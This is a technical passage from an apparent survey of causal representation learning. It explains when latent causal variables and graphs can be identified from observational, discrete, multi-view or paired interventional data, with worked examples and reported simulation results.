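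Xie and colleagues obtain the direction from non-Gaussian noise, with only two pure children per latent variable. Their generalized independent noise condition combines several measurements so that the result is uncorrelated with other measurements, then asks whether it is fully independent of them. Take $V_2 = 0.5V_1 + U_2$, with both variables scaled to variance 1. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ measure $V_1$, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ measure $V_2$, all with loading 1. The combination of $X_1$ and $X_3$ that is uncorrelated with $X_2 = V_1 + e_2$ is

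$$0.5X_1 - X_3 = 0.5e_1 - U_2 - e_3.$$

$V_1$ has dropped out, so the two quantities are independent. Trying the opposite direction means finding the combination that is uncorrelated with $X_4 = 0.5V_1 + U_2 + e_4$, which is

$$X_1 - 0.5X_3 = 0.75V_1 - 0.5U_2 + e_1 - 0.5e_3.$$

The covariance is zero because the contributions of $V_1$ and $U_2$ cancel, but both terms appear in both sums. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such sums can be independent only if every shared term is Gaussian. Ni (2026) uses this theorem in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* to explain why non-Gaussian noise reveals causal direction. For non-Gaussian variables, the test therefore succeeds only in the direction $V_1 \to V_2$. If everything is Gaussian, it succeeds in both directions, so the causal direction stays unknown.

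The algorithm built on this test finds groups of measurements, the number of latent variables behind each group, and the causal order of the groups. It cannot separate two latent variables that have exactly the same children, and the causal order does not determine which of the possible arrows are absent. In simulations with two measurements per latent variable, the algorithm made no errors in grouping the measurements, even with 500 observations, while Silva's tetrad method missed half the latent variables in every run. With three measurements per latent variable and 500 observations, the tetrad method missed 10% of the latent variables and the algorithm missed 20%. Neither missed any at 2,000 observations.

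Analysts can partly check these assumptions by testing for tetrad equalities, independence, and the non-Gaussian data that a linear model with non-Gaussian noise produces. But passing these tests does not prove that the measurements are pure. Xie and colleagues show two structures, one with an arrow between measurements and one without, that their condition cannot distinguish when it compares only separate groups of measurements. They also applied the algorithm to 28 questionnaire items from a study of teacher burnout. It found sensible groups, such as classroom climate and peer support, and its causal order resembled the original study's conclusions. However, it placed three latent variables behind a group of three items, although the theory requires at least six, so that part of the result is not guaranteed.

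### Latent variables with a few discrete states

Many latent variables, such as whether a patient has a disease or a student has mastered subtraction, have only a few states. When they do, the measurements fall into clusters, one for each combination of states, and the number of latent variables can be worked out from the number of clusters. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2021) built on this observation in *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles*, and their theory allows nonlinear relations and any latent graph.

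In an example with two binary latent variables, $X_1$ depends on $V_1$, $X_2$ on $V_2$, and $X_3$ on both. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have two clusters on their own, and $X_3$ has four. The pair $X_1$ and $X_3$ also has four, as does the pair $X_1$ and $X_2$. With binary variables, $k$ latent parents produce $2^k$ clusters, so $X_1$ has one parent, $X_3$ has two, and the pair has two parents in total. They must therefore share $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$ parent. The same calculation gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ shared parents for $X_1$ and $X_2$. Repeating this for every group of measurements shows which latent variable affects which measurement.

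The cluster sizes then give the distribution of the latent variables. Suppose the four clusters in the full data contain 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the cases. If the first two clusters merge in the data on $X_1$ alone, they have the same value of $V_1$. If the first and third merge in the data on $X_2$ alone, they have the same value of $V_2$. The two latent variables therefore agree in 80% of cases, up to the naming of their states. Kivva and colleagues recover this joint distribution, and standard causal discovery then gives the latent graph up to Markov equivalence.

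Recovery requires several conditions. Under the no-twins condition, no two latent variables may have the same observed children, because one variable with four states could replace two such binary variables without changing the data. Among the remaining models, the analyst chooses the one that splits the latent variables as finely as possible. Every combination of latent states must occur, and each must produce a different distribution of measurements. Under the subset condition, the observed children of one latent variable may not be a subset of another's.

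Kivva and colleagues also assume a mixture oracle, a procedure that returns the number, sizes and shapes of the clusters for any group of measurements. Such a procedure exists in principle if, for example, the clusters are Gaussian, and in practice the researchers approximate it with a clustering algorithm. It can fail for yes-or-no measurements. If half the students answer an item correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the overall success rate is 0.6, and the two groups cannot be detected from that item alone.

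Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, do without the oracle by assuming that all latent variables are binary. One disease and a few imperfect tests illustrate their argument. Half the patients are ill, and each test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The results of two tests have the joint distribution

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.34 & 0.16 \\ 0.16 & 0.34 \end{pmatrix}.$$

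Without a latent variable, the tests would be independent and one row of the table would be a multiple of the other. The rows are not proportional, so the table has rank 2 and there must be at least one latent variable. Two tests are not enough to determine the model's parameters, because the table has three free numbers and the model has five unknowns: the share of ill patients and two error rates per test. With a third test, there are seven of each. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal on three-way tables then guarantees that the solution is unique, except that the data cannot determine which group is ill.

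With $K$ latent variables there are $2^K$ combinations of states instead of two, and the argument needs two separate groups of $K$ measurements, with each group able to distinguish all the combinations. Lee and Gu prove that a triangular pattern is enough. In each group, one measurement depends on a single latent variable, the next on another and possibly the first, the next on a third and possibly the first two, and so on. The order of the latent variables may differ between the groups. This double triangular condition allows much denser connections than the special case with no additional links, in which each latent variable has two pure children. For example, reading items in the TOEFL language exam include no pure child for the skill "synthesize and organize", but the design still satisfies the condition.

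By the theorem, the double triangular condition alone rules out any model with fewer latent variables. If the remaining measurements also cover every latent variable, the links from latent variables to measurements are identifiable for a known $K$. If the subset condition holds too, the latent distribution is identifiable, and so is the latent graph up to Markov equivalence.

Lee and Gu also prove that some of these requirements are necessary. If the measurements are categorical, every latent variable needs at least three observed children, for the same reason that the disease needs three tests. The subset condition is also necessary. Suppose that $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent, each equals 1 with probability 0.4, and every measurement that depends on $V_2$ also depends on $V_1$. Define a new variable that equals $V_2$ when $V_1 = 0$ and its opposite when $V_1 = 1$. Each measurement that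 depended on $V_2$ can depend on $V_1$ and the new variable instead, without changing the distribution of the data. But the new variable equals 1 with probability 0.4 when $V_1 = 0$ and 0.6 when $V_1 = 1$, so the new model needs an arrow between the latent variables that the original did not have. Assuming that having more of the latent attributes always raises a response would rule out this substitution.

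An analyst can check these conditions on the fitted graph instead of assuming that the true graph meets them. The theorem requires them of only one of the two models being compared, and the other need only meet the basic assumptions. So if a fitted model satisfies the conditions and matches the data distribution exactly, the true model must be equivalent to it, provided that the true model has binary latent variables, the same $K$, and no arrows between measurements.

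With finite data, the estimated graph can contain errors. Lee and Gu simulated three latent variables in a chain, with eight measurements. On average, the estimated latent graph had 0.57 wrong edges out of three with 1,000 observations and 0.38 with 10,000. When they made one latent variable's connections too dense for the theorem to apply, the average number of wrong edges rose from 1.46 to 1.66 as the data grew. In pupils' answers to fraction problems, they found three skills: finding a common denominator, writing an integer as a fraction, and subtracting integers. All three were connected in the estimated latent graph, so the direction of every arrow remains undetermined.

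*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) relaxes the triangular pattern further. Each latent variable needs only one measurement of its own in each of two groups, and that measurement may also depend on any of the other latent variables. A third group must again cover every latent variable. In return, the result is only generic, meaning that it can fail for exceptional parameter values, which have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random. The response distributions must also come from known families, such as Gaussian or count distributions, and satisfy a monotonicity condition, under which students who have all the skills an item needs do better on it than students who lack any of them.

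For three binary variables, which have eight joint states, the proof uses Kruskal's theorem to determine the distribution of the measurements in each state. The theorem does not determine which state is which, so there are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to assign the names. The links to the measurements and the subset condition reduce these to 48, which are the six orderings of the variables combined with the eight ways of swapping 0 and 1. Monotonicity rules out the swaps, leaving the six orderings. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage of discrete variables, because continuous ones can usually be rescaled, and a cutoff such as "high" then has no fixed place. To estimate the graph, they fit the model, draw artificial latent data from it, and run a standard graph search on those data. This recovers the Markov equivalence class as the sample grows. Monotonicity is natural for exam results but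 harder to justify for pixels, where a latent attribute may brighten some parts of a picture and darken others.

### Restricting the latent distribution

Continuous latent variables that affect every pixel require a different assumption. A mixture of several Gaussians usually lacks the rotational symmetry that prevents recovery with a single one. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the latent variables follow such a mixture, with an unknown number of components, and that the mixing function is piecewise affine, meaning that the latent space divides into regions where the function is linear plus a constant. Neural networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, are piecewise affine. With one component, the model is the ordinary variational autoencoder.

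If two models fit the data, their latent densities agree, after an affine change of coordinates, on a small patch where both mixing functions are affine. A Gaussian-mixture density is analytic, meaning that its values on any patch determine it everywhere, so the agreement extends to the whole space. The latent variables are therefore determined up to an affine map. This rules out the swirling maps that make nonlinear ICA unidentifiable, since those maps bend straight lines.

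Differences between the components can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the latent variables are independent within each component, with variances 1 and 1 in one component and 1 and 4 in the other. Every rotation leaves the variables uncorrelated in the first component, but makes them correlated in the second unless it only swaps or flips the axes. This approach requires the component label to explain all dependence between the latent variables, which leaves little room for causal arrows among them.

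The mixture assumption is hard to refute with data, because a mixture with enough components can approximate any distribution. The theorem is also weaker in practice, because a large ReLU network can approximate a swirling map arbitrarily closely. A model with scrambled latent variables may therefore fit a finite dataset almost as well as the true one.

Nonlinear causal relations can also help if the mixing is linear. Let $V_1 = U_1$ and $V_2 = V_1^2 + U_2$ with standard normal noise, and let the analyst see an invertible linear mixture of the two. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the latent density is

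$$-\tfrac{1}{2}v_1^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_2 - v_1^2)^2.$$

If only $v_2$ changes, the log-density is a parabola with curvature $-1$, whatever the starting point. In every other direction, the curvature varies from point to point. Linear mixing maps lines to lines, so the observed log-density also has exactly one direction of constant curvature. The observation moves in this direction when only $V_2$ changes. The linear function of the observation that stays constant along it is $V_1$, up to shift and scale, so the analyst recovers $V_1$ and learns that it comes first in the causal order.

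$V_2$ can be recovered only as a mixture with its parent $V_1$, because for any number $c$ the variable $V_2 + cV_1$ equals $V_1^2 + cV_1 + U_2$, which is also a nonlinear function of $V_1$ plus Gaussian noise. If the relation between $V_1$ and $V_2$ were linear, the curvature would be constant in every direction and even $V_1$ could not be recovered. The analyst can in principle check whether there is a single direction of constant curvature, although estimating second derivatives of a density takes a lot of data.

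Some assumptions that work for observed variables are useless for latent ones. Ni explains that the full graph of a linear Gaussian model can be identified if all noise terms have the same variance, because the variable with the smallest variance must then be a root. But changing a variable's unit changes its noise variance, and the units of latent variables are arbitrary.

### Restricting the mixing function

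Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed for independent latent variables, assumes that the partial derivatives of the mixing function with respect to different latent variables are orthogonal. In the light tunnel, this would mean that small changes to the red and blue settings move the picture's vector of pixel values in perpendicular directions. The analyst can check orthogonality for a fitted model but not for the true mixing function.

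When the latent variables are causally related, the condition excludes some incorrect models but not all. In the running example, the true mixing is the identity, which satisfies the condition. The spurious ICA solution violates it because its variables move the observation along $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are not perpendicular. But the principal components of the same data are independent Gaussian variables with variances 5.83 and 0.17, and a rotation maps them to the observation. This model satisfies the condition, although its graph has no arrow. The reversed model $V_2 \to V_1$ also satisfies it, since its mixing is the identity too.

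Polynomial mixing gives a stronger result when combined with a condition on the support, the set of values that the latent variables can take together. von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this combination to Ahuja and colleagues (2023), who also use it with interventions. The polynomial part works by counting degrees. Let $X = (V, V^2)$, and suppose that $X$ can also be written as polynomials of degree at most 2 in another variable $Z$. If these two polynomials and the constant 1 are linearly independent, then $Z$ and $Z^2$ are linear combinations of 1, $V$ and $V^2$. If $Z$ contained a $V^2$ term, then $Z^2$ would contain $V^4$, which no such combination contains. So $Z = aV + b$. The same argument works for several latent variables and shows that they can be recovered up to an affine transformation.

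The support condition then separates the variables. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ each range over an interval and every combination of their values can occur, the support is a rectangle, even if the variables are strongly dependent. Any rival model must also have a rectangular support. As with uniform sources in linear ICA, a linear map keeps the rectangle's sides parallel to the axes only if it just relabels, shifts and rescales the axes, so the analyst recovers each variable up to shift and scale. The analyst can then use ordinary causal discovery to look for the graph, usually up to Markov equivalence.

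This assumption fails for some simple causal models. Suppose $U_1$ and $U_2$ in the running example are uniform between $-1$ and 1. Since $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$, $V_2$ can be near 3 only if $V_1$ is near 1, so the support of $(V_1, V_2)$ is a parallelogram. The support of $(U_1, U_2)$ is a rectangle, so the method would return $U_1$ and $U_2$, the spurious ICA solution. Rectangular support in the recovered coordinates therefore doesn't prove that the method has found the causal variables. With Gaussian noise, the support is the whole plane and stays so under every invertible linear map, so the condition provides no information.

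### Causal minimality in image and language models

Another way to choose among models that fit equally well is to take the simplest. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle, called causal minimality, to the concepts inside image and language generators. It uses a hierarchical selection model, which treats an abstract concept as an effect of its parts. "Bicycle", for example, is an effect of wheels, a frame and handlebars in a suitable arrangement. The parts depend on one another because the data are selected for arrangements that make sense.

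For images, minimality means that each concept has few parts. The theorem recovers every concept separately, level by level from the most abstract down, if each part belongs to a distinctive set of concepts. For example, if "cat" involves fur and whiskers, and "panda" involves fur and black patches, the two share fur. The proof compares the distributions of pictures that go with different texts, so the result relies on captions as well as pictures and is closer to the theory of recorded contexts.

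The theorem for language uses only text. Its concepts are discrete, and minimality means that each has as few states as possible. The proof works upwards from the words. Conditional independences show which words or lower-level concepts feed into the same higher-level concept. Two combinations of words then count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about the rest of the text. For instance, "buying balloons" and "ordering a cake" would merge into one state, such as "planning a party", if they had the same implications for the rest of the document. Besides no-twins and maximality, the theorem requires each concept to have fewer states than its parts have jointly. Under these conditions, every concept can be recovered up to relabelling, along with its links to the level below. The alternative model must also satisfy minimality, so this theorem, unlike Lee and Gu's, does not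 rule out less compressed models.

The data can also keep a learner from separating concepts. In Kong and colleagues' example, a learner will treat "knight" and "horse" as one concept if the two always occur together.

To test the approach, they trained sparse autoencoders on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three stages of the process that turns noise into a picture. These autoencoders re-express a network's internal activity through a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then linked the features with a causal discovery algorithm. Switching off the strongest feature at an early, noisy stage changed the picture far more than doing so at a late stage, with a perceptual distance score of 0.220 for the early stage and 0.002 for the late one. Early features also affected about half of the picture's area, compared with about a quarter for late features.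 These results support the idea of a hierarchy from broad to fine.

They do not show that the features are the true concepts, because nobody knows what those are. The experiment also uses a different constraint from the theorem. The theorem limits the number of parts per concept to the true number, which an analyst does not know, whereas a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once. Kong and colleagues regard the autoencoder as an approximation. In their test on the language model Gemma-2-2b-it, they divided each text into three parts by position and linked the features found in each. In one example graph, a feature for pronouns and references to people points to a feature for humorous tone and another for the role of a dog. They judged this graph by whether it made sense to a reader.

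## Pairs observed before and after an intervention (2020–2026)

Matched pairs can rule out models that fit a single dataset equally well, because a model must reproduce how each case changed as well as the distribution of cases. For example, suppose two variables are independent standard normals. Rotating each point about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin leaves their distribution unchanged, so an analyst cannot tell the rotated coordinates from the original variables using a single dataset. But if an experimenter changes only the first variable and moves a case from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$, the rotated coordinates go from $(0.54, 0.84)$ to $(-0.83, 1.82)$, so both change. An analyst who knows that each intervention changes only one variable can therefore reject the rotated model, even without knowing which variable changed.

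This extra constraint is why the first general theorems for causally related latent variables with nonlinear mixing and nonlinear mechanisms assumed matched pairs. General theorems for unpaired interventional data followed in 2023.

### Pairs that share some of their factors

The earliest of these results apply to independent latent variables. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, studied which kinds of partial information, such as pairs of images that match in a known factor, guarantee that a model separates the factors. Their approach needs annotations of what changed in each pair. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, showed that knowing how many factors changed is enough. Their motivating example is a video of a robot arm in which some joint angles change between nearby frames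 and others don't, with no record of which ones changed.

The model has $d$ independent factors. The second image in each pair shares a random subset of $d-k$ factors with the first and has newly drawn values for the other $k$. The mixing function is smooth with a smooth inverse, and the analyst knows $k$. The theorem guarantees componentwise recovery if, for every factor, there are two kinds of pair whose shared subsets overlap in that factor alone. With three factors and $k=1$, for example, some pairs share factors 1 and 2 and others share factors 1 and 3. A quantity that stays constant within both kinds of pair can depend only on factor 1.

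Read literally, this condition excludes pairs that differ in only one factor whenever there are more than three factors. With five factors, for example, any two shared subsets from such pairs have at least three factors in common. Intersecting more than two subsets would still isolate a single factor, so the exclusion seems to come from the condition's wording rather than from a limit of the data.

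To apply the idea, Locatello and colleagues encoded both images with a variational autoencoder and compared the two encodings coordinate by coordinate. They treated a coordinate as shared if its difference fell below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences, and replaced its two values with their average. This heuristic also removes the need to know $k$. They trained 6,000 models on five image datasets and compared them with 9,000 models trained without pairs. The models trained on pairs separated the factors consistently better, and did best when few factors changed. Reconstruction error now helped identify good runs, which it had not done in the earlier experiment without pairs. Annotations helped only when they were complete. An older method's performance dropped when it was given only one of several changed factors.

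### Augmentation, content and style

Machine-learning engineers already produce matched pairs on a large scale. In contrastive learning, they crop, flip or recolour a photograph and train a network to represent the two versions alike while keeping different photographs apart. The resulting representations work well for classifying images. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, explained this success with a causal model. They divide the latent variables into content $c$, which augmentation never changes, and style $s$, which it may change:

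$$c := g_c(U_c), \qquad s := g_s(c, U_s), \qquad X = f(c, s).$$

Content may influence style, but not the reverse. The content variables may depend on one another in any way, as may the style variables. An augmented photograph is then a counterfactual under a soft intervention on style.

Their theorems guarantee block recovery of the content. The theorems assume that every style variable has some chance of changing and can move to any value near its current one. Then a representation that is the same for both versions and keeps as much information as it can is an invertible function of $c$. If the learned content depended on a style variable anywhere, it would do so throughout a small region. In some pairs, that variable would change within the region, so the learned content would differ between the two versions, contradicting the requirement that it be the same.

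A constant representation never changes, but it contains no information. Invertible networks rule it out but are hard to scale up. Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that the network need not be invertible if the training objective also rewards high entropy, which spreads the representation evenly over a cube. The Darmois construction, which causes trouble for observational data, helps here because applying it to the content variables gives a perfect solution that depends only on content. Contrastive learning approximately optimizes the same objective, because pushing different photographs apart spreads the representation out.

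In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned representation predicted content with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. Its R² for style was 0.07 when style was independent of content and 0.80 when content influenced style. The higher value is consistent with the theorem, because a representation of content alone can predict style when content influences it.

Results were less consistent on rendered images of objects from seven classes, with varying light, position and rotation. When the team generated pairs by changing the latent variables directly, the object's class was always recoverable. With image-level augmentation, the score for class was 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 0.14 with small crops alone, but 1.00 with both. Colour distortion can produce combinations of colours that the renderer never does, so the network can encode other invariant features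 in place of class. Rotating the picture changes the object's position as well as its angle. The choice of augmentations therefore determines, partly by accident, what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular caution in medical imaging, where the discarded style may matter.

### Perfect interventions on every variable

Recovering each causal variable separately, along with the graph, requires interventions that reach all of them. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, proved that such pairs are enough under these conditions:

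- The causal graph has no cycles, the distribution is faithful to it, and each noise term can be computed from its variable and that variable's parents.
- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse on the set of possible observations.
- Every latent variable is a real number.
- Each pair comes from a perfect intervention on a single variable or from no intervention. The new value is a random draw, and every variable has a positive probability of being the target.

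The analyst knows neither the targets nor the graph. The theorem states that the distribution of pairs $(X, \tilde X)$ is enough to recover the latent variables componentwise, along with the graph and the mechanisms. The condition on noise terms is restrictive because rewriting an SCM to satisfy it may change the counterfactual outcomes of individual cases. Under mild smoothness assumptions, however, any SCM can be rewritten this way without changing its observational or interventional distributions.

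The running example, $V_1 = U_1$ and $V_2 = 2V_1 + U_2$, shows how the pairs do this, here with $U = (1, 0.5)$. The last column lists the noise values that would produce each state if the original equations still held.

| State of the case | $V$ | Noise values under the original equations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any intervention | (1, 2.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| After setting $V_1$ to 3 | (3, 6.5) | (3, 0.5) |
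| After setting $V_2$ to 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |

The spurious ICA solution takes the last column as its latent variables and has no causal arrow between them. Each intervention changes exactly one entry in that column, whereas setting $V_1$ changes both causal variables, so choosing the model with fewer changes selects the wrong one.

The pairs that target $V_2$ show the error. Another case, with $U = (2, 0.5)$, has $V = (2, 4.5)$, and setting its $V_2$ to 0 requires a noise value of −4. In general, the new noise value is $-2V_1$, but in a model without arrows, a perfect intervention on the second variable cannot depend on the first. If the experimenters instead draw $V_2$ from a standard normal distribution, the new noise value is $\tilde V_2 - 2V_1$. Its correlation with $V_1$ is −0.89, but the spurious solution requires zero.

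The draw has to be random. If the experimenters always set $V_2$ to 0, the variable $V_2(1 + V_1^2)$ would also be 0 after every such intervention, and the analyst could mistake it for $V_2$.

### The proof and its lemma

Suppose two models fit the same pairs, the true one with mixing function $f$ and another with $f'$. The map $\varphi = f'^{-1} \circ f$ translates the true latent variables $V$ into the other model's variables $Z$. The same $\varphi$ must translate the latent state both before and after the intervention.

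The first step of the proof is to group the pairs by intervention target. A pair of latent states has $2n$ coordinates, but a pair with a given target is determined by $n$ noise terms and one new value, so the pairs with that target lie on a surface of dimension $n+1$. In the example, pairs that target $V_1$ satisfy $\tilde V_2 - 2\tilde V_1 = V_2 - 2V_1$, and pairs that target $V_2$ satisfy $\tilde V_1 = V_1$. Two of these surfaces overlap only in a set of probability zero. The map $\varphi$ must therefore carry each surface onto one surface of the rival model, which matches every true target $i$ with one target $i'$ of the rival without using target labels.

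Next, the proof uses the fact that, in the rival model, an intervention on $Z_{i'}$ gives a new value $\tilde Z_{i'}$ that is independent of the case's earlier state. In the true model, $\tilde Z_{i'}$ is a function of the freshly drawn $\tilde V_i$ and the earlier state $V$. This function must therefore turn the distribution of $\tilde V_i$ into the same distribution of $\tilde Z_{i'}$ for every earlier state. It could still do so differently for each earlier state, but the lemma rules this out.

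The lemma is that a differentiable function $h$ from $[0,1]$ to itself that leaves the uniform distribution unchanged is either $h(x) = x$ or $h(x) = 1-x$. The slope of $h$ is never zero, because near a point of zero slope $h$ would squeeze an interval into a much shorter one, whose probability would then exceed its length. So $h$ either always rises or always falls. If it rises, the values below $h(x)$ come exactly from the points below $x$. The values have probability $h(x)$ and the points have probability $x$, so $h(x) = x$. If it falls, the values below $h(x)$ come from the points above $x$, which have probability $1-x$, so $h(x) = 1-x$.

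Replacing each value by its rank extends the lemma to any smooth distribution on the real line, which leaves two options for each variable. The function cannot jump from one option to the other as the earlier state varies smoothly, so it does not depend on the earlier state. Every state of the system can occur after some intervention on $V_i$, so $Z_{i'}$ is a function of $V_i$ alone. In the example, a candidate variable $V_2 + cV_1$ would scatter around $c$ after the intervention for cases with $V_1 = 1$ and around $2c$ for cases with $V_1 = 2$. These centers are equal only if $c = 0$, which rules out the spurious ICA solution, where $c = -2$.

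Recovering the variables also determines the graph. By faithfulness, an intervention on $V_i$ changes $V_j$ exactly when $V_i$ is an ancestor of $V_j$, and relabelling and rescaling the variables preserve this pattern. Applying the lemma again matches the noise terms one to one. The mechanisms must then also agree, and they determine which ancestors are direct causes.

The restriction to real numbers is essential, because infinitely many maps of a circle, such as its rotations, leave the uniform distribution unchanged. Brehmer and colleagues give a counterexample with two angles, where $V_2 = V_1 + U_2$ modulo a full turn and an intervention replaces $V_2$ with a uniformly random angle. The new noise value is $\tilde V_2 - V_1$, which is uniform whatever $V_1$ is, so the spurious ICA solution fits every pair. Hues and orientations are circular, and the team confined them to part of the circle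 in its image experiments. Variables with several dimensions, such as an object's position on a table, have the same problem.

### Explicit and implicit causal graphs

Brehmer and colleagues built two kinds of variational autoencoder on this theory. The explicit model uses the causal variables as its latent variables and contains a graph and mechanisms. It is hard to train because the graph and the variables are each hard to learn without the other. A common failure was a model with roughly the right variables but a reversed arrow in the graph. Such a graph often belongs to the same Markov equivalence class as the true one, so small corrections make the fit worse before they make it better. The team avoided learning the graph by training a separate model for every possible graph and keeping the best. Even so, the median of three runs had the correct graph in only four of six image datasets.

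The implicit model has no graph. Its latent variables are noise encodings, the values in the last column of the table above. Since only the target's encoding changes, the model can infer the target from which entry changed most. For each variable, it also learns a function that combines that variable's new encoding with the other encodings and returns a value independent of the others. In the example, the function for the second variable must be $\tilde e_2 + 2e_1$, which turns the encoding $(1, -2)$ into 0, the value the experimenter set. The coefficient 2 is the effect of $V_1$ on $V_2$, so these functions contain the causal structure. After training, the team extracted the graph either with ENCO, an existing causal discovery algorithm, or by checking which encodings each function depends on.

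The comparison model below has the same design but assumes independent factors. The separation score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far each learned variable carries information about only one true variable. A reversed arrow counts as one graph error.

| Data | Separation score: implicit / independent | Graph errors with ENCO: implicit / independent | Accuracy on intervention targets, both models |
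|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, synthetic | 0.99 / 0.35 | 0 / 1 | 0.96 |
| Rendered objects, three variables, average over six graphs | 0.99 / 0.82 | 0 / 1.67 | 0.98 |
| Simulated robot arm and three lights | 0.97 / 0.34 | 0 / 5 | 1.00 |

The two models identified the targets equally well, although the independent model learned the wrong variables. The example predicts this, since the noise terms also change one at a time.

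All of this evidence comes from simulators, and the image experiments had at most four variables. The method broke down when the lights had discrete states, which the theorem does not cover. In synthetic tests with linear mechanisms and variables mixed by a random rotation, recovery was reliable up to about ten variables and worsened beyond that. *Diffusion Based Causal Representation Learning* (2023) keeps the same kind of pairs and the noise encodings but learns the representation with a diffusion model.

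### Untargeted variables and soft interventions

The theorem does not cover systems in which some variables are never targeted because changing them is impossible or unsafe. What can still be recovered depends on which variables those are. In the example, pairs that target only $V_2$ are sufficient. $V_1$ never changes within a pair, so it can be recovered as content, and the lemma then determines $V_2$. If only $V_1$ is targeted, the spurious ICA solution fits every pair, and the analyst cannot tell whether there is an arrow between $V_1$ and $V_2$. The quantity that stays constant within these pairs is $V_2 - 2V_1$, which is the noise term $U_2$, not a causal variable.

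In larger systems, untargeted variables can also stay mixed with one another. If a chain $V_1 \to V_2 \to V_3$ has interventions only on $V_3$, then $V_1$ and $V_2$ form a single content block, and neither their separate values nor the arrow between them can be recovered. In their 2023 work on unpaired data, von Kügelgen and colleagues summarise the augmentation result as recovery of the variables that are not downstream of the intervention. Brehmer and colleagues left fully describing the intermediate cases to future work. They also note that neither this method nor any other they know can recover a latent variable that has no direct effect on the observation.

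They consider perfect interventions the least realistic requirement. If soft interventions are allowed, componentwise recovery fails even when every variable is targeted. Suppose an intervention on $V_2$ reduces the coefficient of $V_1$ from 2 to 1 and draws new noise. A model with $V_2 + V_1$ in place of $V_2$ produces exactly the same pairs, with the coefficient falling from 3 to 2. Any extension to soft interventions therefore needs a further restriction.

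One such restriction is on the form of the change. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022) studies perturbations that add a fixed amount to one latent variable, or to each member of a small block. If the blocks do not overlap, the latent variables are recoverable up to mixing within each block. An analyst can test the assumed block size by applying held-out perturbations and counting how many learned variables change. The method allows several variables to change at once, but it requires the changes to be sparse, and intervening on one variable also changes the variables it affects. In the running example, adding 1 to $V_1$ also adds 2 to $V_2$, while adding 1 to $V_2$ changes nothing else. Both changes are sparse only in the coordinates $U_1$ and $U_2$, so the method would return the spurious ICA solution.

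### Several views of one case

Pairs can also come from measuring the same case in different ways, without an intervention. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a medical patient. An X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to the surrounding tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection. Each view depends on only some of the latent variables, through its own mixing function, and the latent variables may be causally related.

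The main theorem guarantees block recovery of whatever any group of views has in common. Yao and colleagues illustrate it with six latent variables and four views:

| View | Latent variables it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 share the block {1, 2, 3, 5}, views 1, 2 and 3 share {1, 2, 3}, and all four share {1, 2}. No group of views separates variable 1 from variable 2, because every view that depends on one also depends on the other. Variable 3 cannot be recovered on its own either, even though {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} are both known, because any mixture of variable 3 with the first two would complete the larger block equally well. The part of a view outside a shared block can be recovered if it is independent of the rest, but causally related variables are usually dependent.

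The training objective is the same as for augmentation and encourages alignment between views and high entropy. Applying it directly would require a separate set of encoders for every group of views, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of views. Yao and colleagues therefore train one encoder per view, together with learned on-off switches that select the coordinates each group shares. Another term in the objective favors sharing as many coordinates as possible, so the analyst needs to know only the number of latent variables behind each view, not the block sizes. The method still assumes that each view exactly determines its own latent variables, which is a strong assumption for a noisy scan. Gamella and colleagues have since tested the method on the light tunnel.

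Komanduri and colleagues describe a related 2023 result for unmatched observations that each depend on a different subset of the latent variables. The result covers only linear mixing, where the variables can be recovered individually.

### Where matched pairs come from

The standard objection to these theorems is that nobody has such pairs outside simulators, robotics and augmentation. Measuring the active genes of a single cell usually destroys it, so a biologist cannot measure the same cell again after an intervention. Brehmer and colleagues, who had in mind a camera recording a person or robot acting on a system, accept much of the objection and call their setting "currently far from practical". Two frames of a video are unlikely to share their noise terms exactly, and nobody has tested how well the theory approximates real recordings.

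In this example, sorting pairs by target relies on the noise shared between the two frames. If $U_2$ changes a little between them, $\tilde V_2 - 2\tilde V_1$ no longer equals $V_2 - 2V_1$, so the pairs that target $V_1$ fill all four dimensions instead of a three-dimensional surface, and the sorting fails. If all the noise is redrawn, the two frames are independent draws, and pairing them adds no information. Small changes in the noise may do little harm in practice, since a model can still look for the variable that moved most, but no theorem here covers them.

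*Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark of scenes before and after an action, includes both photorealistic simulations and real-world recordings. It assumes that each action affects one or a few properties of an object, and notes that earlier work often assumes identical noise in both observations. Time-series methods avoid that assumption by modelling how the noise changes from one frame to the next. Data augmentation supplies unlimited pairs with the same underlying scene, but it can change only what image editing can change, and it recovers latent variables in blocks rather than individually. Multiple views are the most widely available option, because hospitals and laboratories already measure the same case with several instruments. They also recover blocks, which are small only if the instruments overlap in the right way.

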